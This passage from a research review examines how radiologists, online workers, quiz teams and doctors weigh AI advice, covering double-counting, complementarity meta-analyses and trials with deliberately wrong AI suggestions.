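| Treats it as independent of her own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The double-counting rule fits far better than the other two. The estimate of b was 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. This is close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for the online workers in ChatBench.

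Such a rule can mislead a radiologist. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding and, for one patient, a radiologist puts the chance at 40% and the AI puts it at 30%. Compared with the 15% base rate, the AI's 30% is evidence that the finding is present. If she treats it as independent of her own assessment and gives it full weight, she goes up from 40% to 62%. With the estimated weights she goes up to 47%, so she still becomes more confident even though the AI's figure was lower than hers.

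Whether she should have gone up depends on what the AI usually gives for X-rays that look like this to her. If it usually gives 50%, then 30% is low for such an image and she should go below 40%. On average, the radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their reports, while the simulated perfect user lowered its own.

Giving the AI too little weight can't cause this harm by itself. Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up when she puts the chance of disease above 50%, and the AI's evidence, judged correctly, should move her from 40% to 60%. If she gives it three-quarters of the proper weight, she reaches 55% and rightly changes her decision. If she gives it a quarter, she reaches 45% and makes the same decision she would have made without the AI. She always moves toward the right answer and never past it, so she changes her decision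 only when a perfect user would too. Someone who gives the AI too much weight can go past the right answer, and someone who double-counts can move in the wrong direction.

This argument requires d to be exactly 1. With d at 0.88, a radiologist who thinks there is a 10% chance of a finding and learns nothing from the AI will report about 13%, so she can do harm without double-counting. Agarwal and colleagues regard 0.88 as close enough to 1 for the argument to hold.

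### Where double-counting should help and hurt

If the radiologists double-counted, we should be able to predict which cases the AI would make worse. The researchers sorted the readings by whether double-counting would move the radiologist in the right direction without going too far, in the right direction but perhaps too far, or in the wrong direction. The table shows how much the radiologists' distance from the specialists' verdict changed when they saw the AI's predictions, so negative numbers are improvements. The last three columns are simulations.

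| Effect of double-counting | Share of cases | Observed | Double-counts and underweights | Only underweights | Perfect user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 | −0.085 |

Only the rule with both mistakes predicts the direction of all three effects correctly. The other two predict that the AI will help everywhere. But the effects predicted by the rule with both mistakes are much too small. It produces about half of the observed harm in the cases where double-counting misleads, almost none of the harm in the largest group, and less than a fifth of the benefit in the cases where the AI helped, so something else must account for much of what the radiologists did.

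Part of the observed pattern could be an artefact, because the researchers used a radiologist's reading without the AI both to sort the case and as the baseline for measuring her gain. If that reading was badly off by chance, the case is more likely to land in the group where the AI has most to correct, and her next reading will probably be better whether or not she sees the AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show how misleading using the same data twice can be, with data from 140 of the same radiologists. When they measured skill and gains on the same patients, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit much more from the AI, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate patients for the two measurements.

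The same caution applies to another result in Agarwal and colleagues' paper, that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. The caution doesn't apply when cases are sorted by the AI's prediction alone, so the harm from the AI's unsure predictions is better evidence that something goes wrong when radiologists combine its predictions with their own judgment.

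Fear of being sued could also make radiologists raise their estimates in response to the AI but never lower them. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple version of this, in which a radiologist reports whichever is higher, her own probability or the AI's. That version can't explain why radiologists lowered their estimates, and improved them, when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

### Sending each case to the radiologist or the AI

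If radiologists use the AI badly, a hospital might do better by choosing who decides each case. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for airspace opacity, using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10, a prediction costs nothing, and a false alarm is half as bad as a missed finding. They varied the dollar cost of a missed finding.

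If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI should decide when it is confident that the finding is absent. Radiologists who see such a prediction improve, but they remain less accurate than the AI because they give it too little weight. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do better still if they don't see its prediction.

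Radiologists working alone make mistakes equivalent to about 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. The most accurate policy for dividing cases between radiologists and the AI lowers that number and saves $4.90 per case in radiologists' time. If radiologists used the AI perfectly, the best policy would send many more cases to the radiologist and the AI together. Even then, if a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would only have agreed with it in those cases.

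This result is based on the radiologists' recorded performance, not the estimated rule, so it holds even if double-counting is the wrong explanation for their mistakes. But it considers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist reading a real X-ray has to look for all of them. It also assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment. Under such a policy, they would know that the AI was uncertain about every case they were given, and could partly infer its prediction from that.

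Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, has since argued in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (2025). In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing both which cases to send to a person and how to present the AI's output to her.

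### How much depends on the standard and the model

Whether the AI was better than most radiologists depends on who sets the standard. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the comparison using the average opinion of the other participants instead of the five specialists' verdict. The AI then beat only 43% of the radiologists if those participants had seen the clinical history, and 48% if they had seen the X-ray alone. Each of these standards agrees with the specialists in about 89% of cases, but the disagreements in the rest are enough to make the AI about average. If the participants' standard is nearer the truth, the best policy would presumably leave fewer cases to the AI.

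The average effect of the AI also depends on the standard, though it is never a large gain. It is a slight improvement (−0.006) if the standard is the specialists' average probability instead of their yes/no verdict, and a clear deterioration (+0.019) if the standard comes from the participants who saw only the X-ray. The clinical history doesn't help by that last standard either. The specialists had read the history, so some of its benefit when measured against their judgments may come from the radiologists having read the same notes. Agarwal and colleagues report that confident predictions help and uncertain ones harm under all the standards they tried.

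The evidence that radiologists trust themselves much more than the AI is also weaker than the figures of 0.26 and 0.88 suggest. People can use a probability slider differently, and someone who sets it at 40% may be right 25% of the time. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own judgments for this, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. By these estimates, the radiologists underweighted both sources and weighted them almost equally. The double-counting rule still fitted better than the alternatives.

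But Agarwal and colleagues tested only two possibilities, that radiologists ignore the overlap completely or that they allow for it fully. The radiologists may well have had some idea of the overlap but corrected for it too little. When calculating what the AI adds, the researchers also assumed that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything she and the AI both took from the image, which nobody can check directly.

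Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, but not the method for estimating and choosing between the rules. Researchers who choose a method after seeing the data can unintentionally pick one that favours a particular answer. It is reassuring that the same rule came out best when Agarwal and colleagues included every finding for which the AI gave a prediction, and when they used a different statistical method.

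The researchers also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had wrong beliefs about the AI. A radiologist who believes that the AI is less accurate than it is, or that it uses different features of the image, could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still show the same b and the same double-counting. When asked afterwards, only 16% of participants said they thought the AI was inaccurate, which is weak evidence against simple distrust. Participants also had to know that the AI used the X-ray and not the history, so they knew its information overlapped with theirs, but they had little way of knowing how much.

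A radiologist who misunderstands the AI needs better information about it, and one who reasons badly needs practice in combining probabilities. Alex Moehring, a co-author of the study, recommended such training in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). Like Kong and colleagues, Moehring also suggested building AI that focuses on what people miss, which would reduce the double-counting whatever its cause.

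CheXpert is several years old, and the radiologists used it for at most a few sessions. People may use a tool differently after more time with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans after a hospital system introduced an approved AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Agarwal and colleagues might have found a higher b if their experiment had lasted two years. But the fall in rejections doesn't show that the radiologists got better at choosing which flags to reject. They could also have accepted more of the AI's advice while still counting shared evidence twice.

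### Which radiologists gained

The AI improved the average performance of 48% of the radiologists on the two main findings. Yu and colleagues looked at 15 findings and found that years of experience, specialising in the chest, and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would gain. Neither did skill without the AI. Radiologists who were better than their colleagues without the AI generally remained better with it.

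Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a clearer pattern among all 227 radiologists by looking at skill and self-knowledge together. Martin turned each probability into a yes/no answer and compared a radiologist's average confidence in those answers with how often she was right. Among radiologists with a similar gap between confidence and accuracy, the less accurate ones gained more from the AI. When accuracy was similar, those with a smaller gap gained more. Both plausibly matter because a weaker radiologist has more mistakes to correct, and one who knows her own limits can better judge when to accept correction.

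Neither trait on its own has a statistically significant relationship with the gain, and for self-knowledge the relationship is almost exactly zero. More accurate radiologists also tended to have smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy, so leaving out either trait obscures the effect of the other. Both effects are small. Accuracy across the 15 findings rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with the AI, and a typical difference between radiologists in either trait is associated with a difference in gain of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and the result for self-knowledge loses statistical significance in several checks, including one that measures the gap between confidence and accuracy differently.

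The AI's accuracy on a case predicted the effect of seeing its prediction much better than anything about the radiologist did. Yu and colleagues measured each report's distance from the specialists' average probability on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was within 20 points of that average, seeing its prediction brought the radiologists 0.7 points closer. It moved them 16.8 points further away when the AI was more than 80 points out, though errors that large were very rare. If the radiologists had been able to recognise the AI's worst mistakes, they would have ignored them and been no less accurate.

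Some of the AI's errors helped. When its prediction was 20 to 40 points too low, the radiologists' reports improved by 2.7 points, and when it was 20 to 40 points too high, they worsened by 2.9 points. A likely reason is that the radiologists tended to overestimate. On the two main findings, their reports averaged 23%, while the specialists counted a finding as present in about 15% of cases, so a prediction that was too low could move the radiologists' reports closer to the right answer.

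Yu and colleagues warn against inferring too much from these figures about how the radiologists think. The X-rays that the AI gets badly wrong may be unusual in other ways, and radiologists may respond differently to them for reasons unrelated to its advice. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the X-rays, Yu and colleagues suggest showing radiologists predictions chosen by the researchers.

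## Laboratory tests of telling right advice from wrong

In a laboratory task, researchers know the right answer to every question, so they can check whether people accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Many experiments instead report cruder measures, such as the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments that reported all three, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

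Some of the experiments tested several displays or measured several outcomes, which gave 370 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues put these on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI did slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). They did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but this figure may be too high, because there were signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people.

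People can use an AI's advice to improve on their own performance even if they can't tell when it is right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%, she will reach 70% by tossing a coin to decide whose answer to use, but she will never beat 80% that way. When people choose from a fixed set of answers and do better than either they or the AI would alone, they must usually be choosing well between their own answer and the AI's.

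Beating the better of the human and the AI is a hard test, though. Researchers learn which was better only after the experiment, and when the two are close, taking the higher of two noisy averages makes the baseline slightly too high. It may also be the wrong test in practice. If the law requires a human decision, the AI only has to help the human, and a hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy if its doctors catch the rare disastrous error. Vaccaro and colleagues recognise both practical points. They use the hard test because most people who recommend combining humans and AI expect the combination to beat either alone, since otherwise one could just use the better of the two.

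The average also combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
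| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Classifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's. With the reviews, participants could have reached 69% accuracy by accepting the AI's answer in 78% of disagreements, chosen at random. With the birds, they must have settled on the right answer in about 86% of the cases where either they or the AI, but not both, had it, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. Someone who is right about 55% of reviews does barely better than chance, so she has almost no basis for checking the AI's answer.

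The results vary far more than chance would explain, and this split accounts for only some of the variation. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference on average, but a later reanalysis suggests that giving participants feedback does make a difference. Results also depended on the kind of task. In about 85% of the comparisons, people chose among fixed options, and pairs did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). In tasks such as writing, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

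### Judging the algorithm's accuracy

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether people can judge their own accuracy and an algorithm's. They asked 1,156 online workers to estimate the chance that defendants would be re-arrested or miss a court date, and 732 to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Each worker saw 40 real cases. Some worked alone, and the rest saw a statistical model's estimate in one of five formats, such as a plain number or a number with an explanation.

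Each estimate earned a score of

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and workers with higher scores got more money. On the defendants, workers averaged 0.750 alone and 0.774 when they saw the plain number, while the model scored 0.803. On the loans, the three figures were 0.757, 0.802 and 0.823. The model's estimates helped, but workers would have done better still by copying them.

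At the end, the workers rated their own confidence and the model's accuracy. Green and Chen compared these ratings with actual accuracy in each of the ten combinations of five formats and two settings. More confident workers were not reliably more accurate in any of the ten, and in two they were less accurate. Workers who happened to see more accurate estimates never rated the model reliably higher, and in three combinations they rated it lower. Green and Chen also checked whether workers relied on the model more when its estimate was better. Workers did so in one combination, did the opposite in three, and showed no clear pattern in six.

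Workers in four of the five formats did not learn what had happened in each case, so they could hardly have noticed whether the model was doing well. The more informative result is that workers who did see the outcomes were no better at rating the model.

The case-by-case test is also very demanding. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 defendants a 30% chance of re-arrest. About 30 of them will be re-arrested, and the model will get a poor score for each one, although its estimate was as reasonable for them as for the other 70. To rely on it less in those 30 cases, a worker would have to know something the model didn't. The loan workers saw only the facts the model used, and the workers judging defendants saw those facts plus race and gender. Even a perfect user would therefore have had little reason to rely on the model more in some cases than in others. This makes the six comparisons with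 no clear pattern weak evidence of poor judgment, though it doesn't excuse the three in which workers relied less on the better estimates. Workers also let the model raise their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones.

Green and Chen asked workers how they had used the model. Some said they nearly always followed it, and others said they ignored it. Some said they started from the model's estimate and adjusted it, or started from their own and moved towards the model's. Others said they relied on the model only when they felt unsure. Of these strategies, only the last clearly involves relying on the model more in some cases than in others.

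### Giving all advice the same weight

People have a better reason to vary their reliance when they sometimes know things that the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked online participants to forecast demand for 20 products using an algorithm's forecasts. The researchers expected participants to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, and to give the algorithm's roughly the same weight for every product, whether or not they had useful private information about it.

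An example shows why this is a mistake. A shop manager and an algorithm both forecast sales of two products from the same data. The algorithm reads the data correctly and forecasts 100 for each product. The manager misreads the data, which makes her guesses 20 too high. Her w is one half, so she settles on the average of her guess and the algorithm's forecast. She knows nothing else about the first product, so she guesses 120 and settles on 110, when the right forecast is 100. For the second product, she also knows that a rival shop has run out of stock, which will add 60 sales. She guesses 180 and settles on 140, when the right forecast is 160.

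She should have accepted the algorithm's forecast for the first product and moved further from it for the second. A w of 1 would have been right for the first product and 0.25 for the second, so no single weight works for both. More generally, if e is her error in reading the shared data and p is the effect of what only she knows, then

her forecast = algorithm's forecast + (1 − w)(e + p),

while the right forecast is the algorithm's plus p. A lower w lets her keep more of her private information, but also more of her error.

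Balakrishnan and colleagues found that participants leaned towards a constant weight, which raised their forecasting error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which factors the algorithm took into account cut the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. In a third, the researchers tried to get participants to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's forecast using only their private information, which cut the error by 34%. With this method, the shop manager would start from 100, ask herself what she knows that the algorithm doesn't, and add 60.

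This method also prevents double-counting, because the shared data affects the final forecast only once, through the algorithm. But it requires the person to know what information the algorithm lacks and how much that information should change the forecast. It also depends on the algorithm processing its data well. If the algorithm had processed the sales figures incorrectly, the manager would have carried the error into her answer, and she would have had no independent forecast that might have alerted her to it.

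People should also give an algorithm's advice more weight when the algorithm is more confident. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. They may have discounted confident advice as heavily as tentative advice, though a general distrust of AI could have the same effect.

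### Acceptance rates and their baseline

Some later experiments report acceptance separately for right and wrong advice. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, used-car buyers accepted right advice 11 percentage points more often than wrong advice, but their existing knowledge of cars could explain some or all of this gap.

If someone ignores the AI's advice on yes/no questions, is right 60% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the AI's, her answers will match 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, a gap of 20 points. Someone who did the same but was right about 55% of the time would show the car buyers' gap.

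Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. For experiments that didn't do this, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance from a control group that saw no advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI about a case, but only 10% of the people who saw its advice do, then an estimated 30 of every 40 people who would have disagreed accepted the advice, or 75%. The researchers average these rates separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. If the people who saw the advice disagreed with the AI more often than the control group did, the researchers count the rate as zero instead of negative, so random variation can make it look as if people accepted advice that had no effect.

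*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring, and included a control group that saw no AI suggestions. When the AI suggested a wrong label, tutors who saw it were wrong 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%, so the tutors' expertise protected them only modestly. The control group made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, which means the wrong labels caused some, but not all, of the errors.

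### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

Experienced quiz players did much better at telling right advice from wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments with 23 players in nine teams. Each team chose two AI agents from a pool of 16, which entrants in an open competition had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions that tested how teams used advice, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw each agent's answer, explanation and stated confidence before giving a final answer. The question writers had tried to find questions that would expose different weaknesses in people and AI.

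The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. An agent chosen at random from each team's two was right 59.4% of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. The teams achieved complementarity even though the people were weaker than the AI. In the meta-analysis, pairs like this tended to do worse than the AI alone. But the strongest of the 16 agents was right about 80% of the time alone, so a team that always copied it might have done almost as well.

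Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their chances for help, meaning cases where their first answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in what the agents wrote. Teams that began with the right answer let the AI mislead them 1.7% of the time. Both rates are low partly because most of the cases were easy:

| | Missed a chance for help | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
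| **All cases** | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| **Team was unsure** | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
| **Team was confident** | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| **An agent agreed with the team** | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| **Neither agent agreed with the team** | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

In 820 of the 998 chances for help, the team was unsure of its answer or had none, so accepting the AI's answer risked little. In 604 of the 666 cases where the team was right, at least one agent agreed with it.

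The best test comes from cases where a team was confident and neither agent agreed with it. Teams changed their answer in 91.7% of the 157 cases where they were wrong and an agent had the right answer, and in 8.9% of the 56 cases where they were right. The car buyers accepted right and wrong advice at much more similar rates. Quiz players can probably recognise many answers that they couldn't recall. They can also check a suggestion against the clues in the question, while someone judging whether a used car is overpriced has no similar way to check advice.

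In the 31 cases where one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other agent had the right one, teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the teams may also have been following a reasonable policy of siding with the majority when one agent agreed with them. That policy will often lead to the right answer, and these 31 cases include only those in which the majority was wrong.

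Agreement between the agents also strongly influenced teams. Teams switched 82% of the time when both agents gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one was right. These percentages must come from a different set of cases than those in the table, because teams missed only 0.7% of their chances for help when the agents agreed and 6.2% when they disagreed.

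An observer watched recordings of the games and noted how teams chose between conflicting answers. In about 55% of the revised answers, teams followed the agents when the agents agreed with each other, and all of these answers were right. However, the analysis left out cases where neither the team nor the agents had the right answer, which makes agreement look safer than it is. When the agents disagreed, teams that relied on their own knowledge of the subject were right about 91% of the time. Teams that went by the agents' stated confidence were right about half the time, but there were only around 11 such cases.

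The teams were worse at judging explanations. Gor and colleagues tested how well 57 features of each explanation predicted which explanation a team would choose and whether the answer was right. Quotation marks predicted the team's choice 70% of the time and similarity to the question's wording 66% of the time, but both were poor predictors of whether the answer was right. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question, and these ratings predicted whether the answer was right 76% of the time. Citing specific clues was the only feature that ranked highly as a predictor of both the team's choice and a right answer. GPT-4o may have known some of the answers, so its ratings could partly reflect whether the answer was right, not just how good the explanation was.

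Over the tournaments, teams improved from 27% to 75% correct at choosing between agents that disagreed. Gor and colleagues attribute this to learning. But weaker teams dropped out before the final rounds, and each round had questions on a different theme, so changes in the teams and questions may explain some of the improvement.

In another part of the game, agents could answer questions on their own, so teams had to decide whether to trust an agent before seeing its answers. A team could mute an agent for the rest of the game, and one did so immediately after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them all active, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain available from perfect muting. They usually muted an agent too late. Muting depends on an agent's overall reliability,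 which people can judge by watching it, whereas choosing between two answers requires some way to assess the answers themselves.

### Stakes, expertise and private information

Laboratory participants usually risk no more than a small bonus, and they may try harder when more is at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested the effect of payment in five experiments. Participants could decline to answer a question, and the AI's advice was usually wrong. Those with access to the AI almost never declined. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but were right only about a third as often, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right.

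When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less, gave more accurate answers and admitted ignorance somewhat more often, though still far less often than people without AI. This is evidence that carelessness was only part of the problem, but the payments were small, and we can't infer from them how a judge or a doctor would behave. Advice that is wrong most of the time is also uncommon, so a person who expects an AI to be as reliable as the ones she normally uses has some reason to follow it until she learns otherwise.

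Expertise didn't explain much of the variation in the meta-analysis, where the type of participant made no clear difference. The quiz players' results suggest that expertise helps most when it lets people check an answer. Professional knowledge may do this in some jobs but not others, so a result from online workers could understate how well people in one profession tell right advice from wrong but be about right for another.

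Private information is harder to reproduce in the laboratory. Many tasks, including Green and Chen's loan task, give the person and the algorithm the same facts. This removes one of the main reasons for having a person make the final decision, so such tasks may understate what people could contribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues did study private information, but a caseworker or a doctor also has to work out which facts the algorithm is missing and whether they matter.

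Researchers can measure the effects of advice and its format by randomly assigning whether participants see advice and in what format. But they seldom randomize whether the advice about a given case is right or wrong. As with the radiologists, people may therefore seem bad at rejecting wrong advice partly because the cases the algorithm gets wrong are unusual.

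## Trials that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of unusual cases by controlling the advice. They take cases with known answers, plant errors in some of the suggestions, and compare clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right, wrong or absent. If they also randomly choose which clinicians see the errors, everyone faces the same cases and only the advice differs.

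Several of the best-known trials have no group that works without advice. If right advice raises doctors' accuracy by G points over what they would reach alone, and wrong advice lowers it by L points, then a trial that only compares right advice with wrong advice measures G + L. A large total could mean that wrong advice does a lot of harm, or just that right advice does a lot of good.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

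In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms by BI-RADS category, a standard scale for findings in breast images. The researchers simulated an AI that suggested a category for each mammogram, and the radiologists thought it was real. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

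| Experience | Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading came with a suggestion, so we don't know how accurate the readers were without one. The 80% from which accuracy is often said to have "fallen" to 20% is their accuracy with right suggestions. The inexperienced group got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right overall. If they would have got 70% right alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 10 points, wrong ones lowered it by about 50, and the advice hurt them on balance. If they would have got 50% right alone, right suggestions raised it by about 30 points, wrong ones lowered it by about 30, and the advice helped on balance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical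 reasoning, also points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than the 12 in 40 in this study.

The very experienced readers may have resisted the wrong suggestions better, or they may just be better at reading mammograms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares readings with and without AI, and experience did seem to protect readers in that study. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

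In a larger study of ear infections, wrong advice reduced experienced doctors' accuracy about as much as students'. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. The participants chose among three diagnoses, then went through the same images again with probabilities from an invented AI, which was wrong about three images. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the images where the advice was right and fell from 41% to 25% on the three where it was wrong. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience lost 20 points to the wrong advice (from 56% to 36%), and students lost 18 (from 35% to 17%).

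The participants in this study also barely distinguished right advice from wrong. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the advice was right, they corrected it 51% of the time (784 of 1,530 cases). When their first diagnosis was right and the advice was wrong, they gave it up 54% of the time (174 of 322). Some of these changes had nothing to do with the advice, since participants also abandoned 9% of the right diagnoses that the AI agreed with. Everyone saw wrong advice on the same three images, which were hard, so people may have been easier to sway on them.

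An AI can also give wrong advice by failing to mark a cancer. In a study by Yan Chen and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The researchers planted no errors but picked cases so that the AI was wrong about 28 of the 60. Among the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% alone and 39% with the AI. But on healthy women whose scans the AI had marked, they were right more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). The AI attached a suspicion score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried about the same spot.

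### Faulty advice from a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 14.0 points lower for diagnostic reasoning than those with the original suggestions (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18.3 points less often.

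Those figures average the cases with sound advice and the cases with faulty advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the faulty advice was probably larger still.

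However, the comparison group received good advice, so we can't tell from this trial alone whether faulty advice made doctors do worse than they would have without AI. Good advice may have helped these doctors a great deal. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 58 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan worked through similar cases, and those with a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those with conventional resources. If good advice added as much in the later trial, the doctors who got wrong advice scored roughly what they would have with no advice. This comparison is rough because scores with good advice were higher in the later trial. The later trial also had no untrained doctors, as Sánchez notes, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

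Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found that doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases when they could see it and in 40.4% when they couldn't. Only the 16.5-point difference can be due to the advice. Doctors defer to human experts too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

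### Doctors who do worse than the model alone

In other trials, doctors had access to good advice but gained little from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 US doctors access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and another 25 only the usual resources. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

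Some of the doctors probably rejected right advice, but others may never have seen advice as good as GPT-4 gave when used alone. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and most of those with GPT-4 used such tools less than once a month, while the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone. The scoring also gave credit for listing findings for and against each possible diagnosis, which a model may do more fully than a doctor with ten minutes per case.

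A follow-up trial suggests that how doctors got the advice mattered a lot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring with 70 doctors. The team set up GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and comment on every diagnosis. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than either group that used it. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

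The AI's analysis was less independent of the doctor's opinion than the researchers had intended. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had. When the doctor went first, the AI's agreement was therefore weaker confirmation of her diagnoses, because it partly reflected her own opinion.

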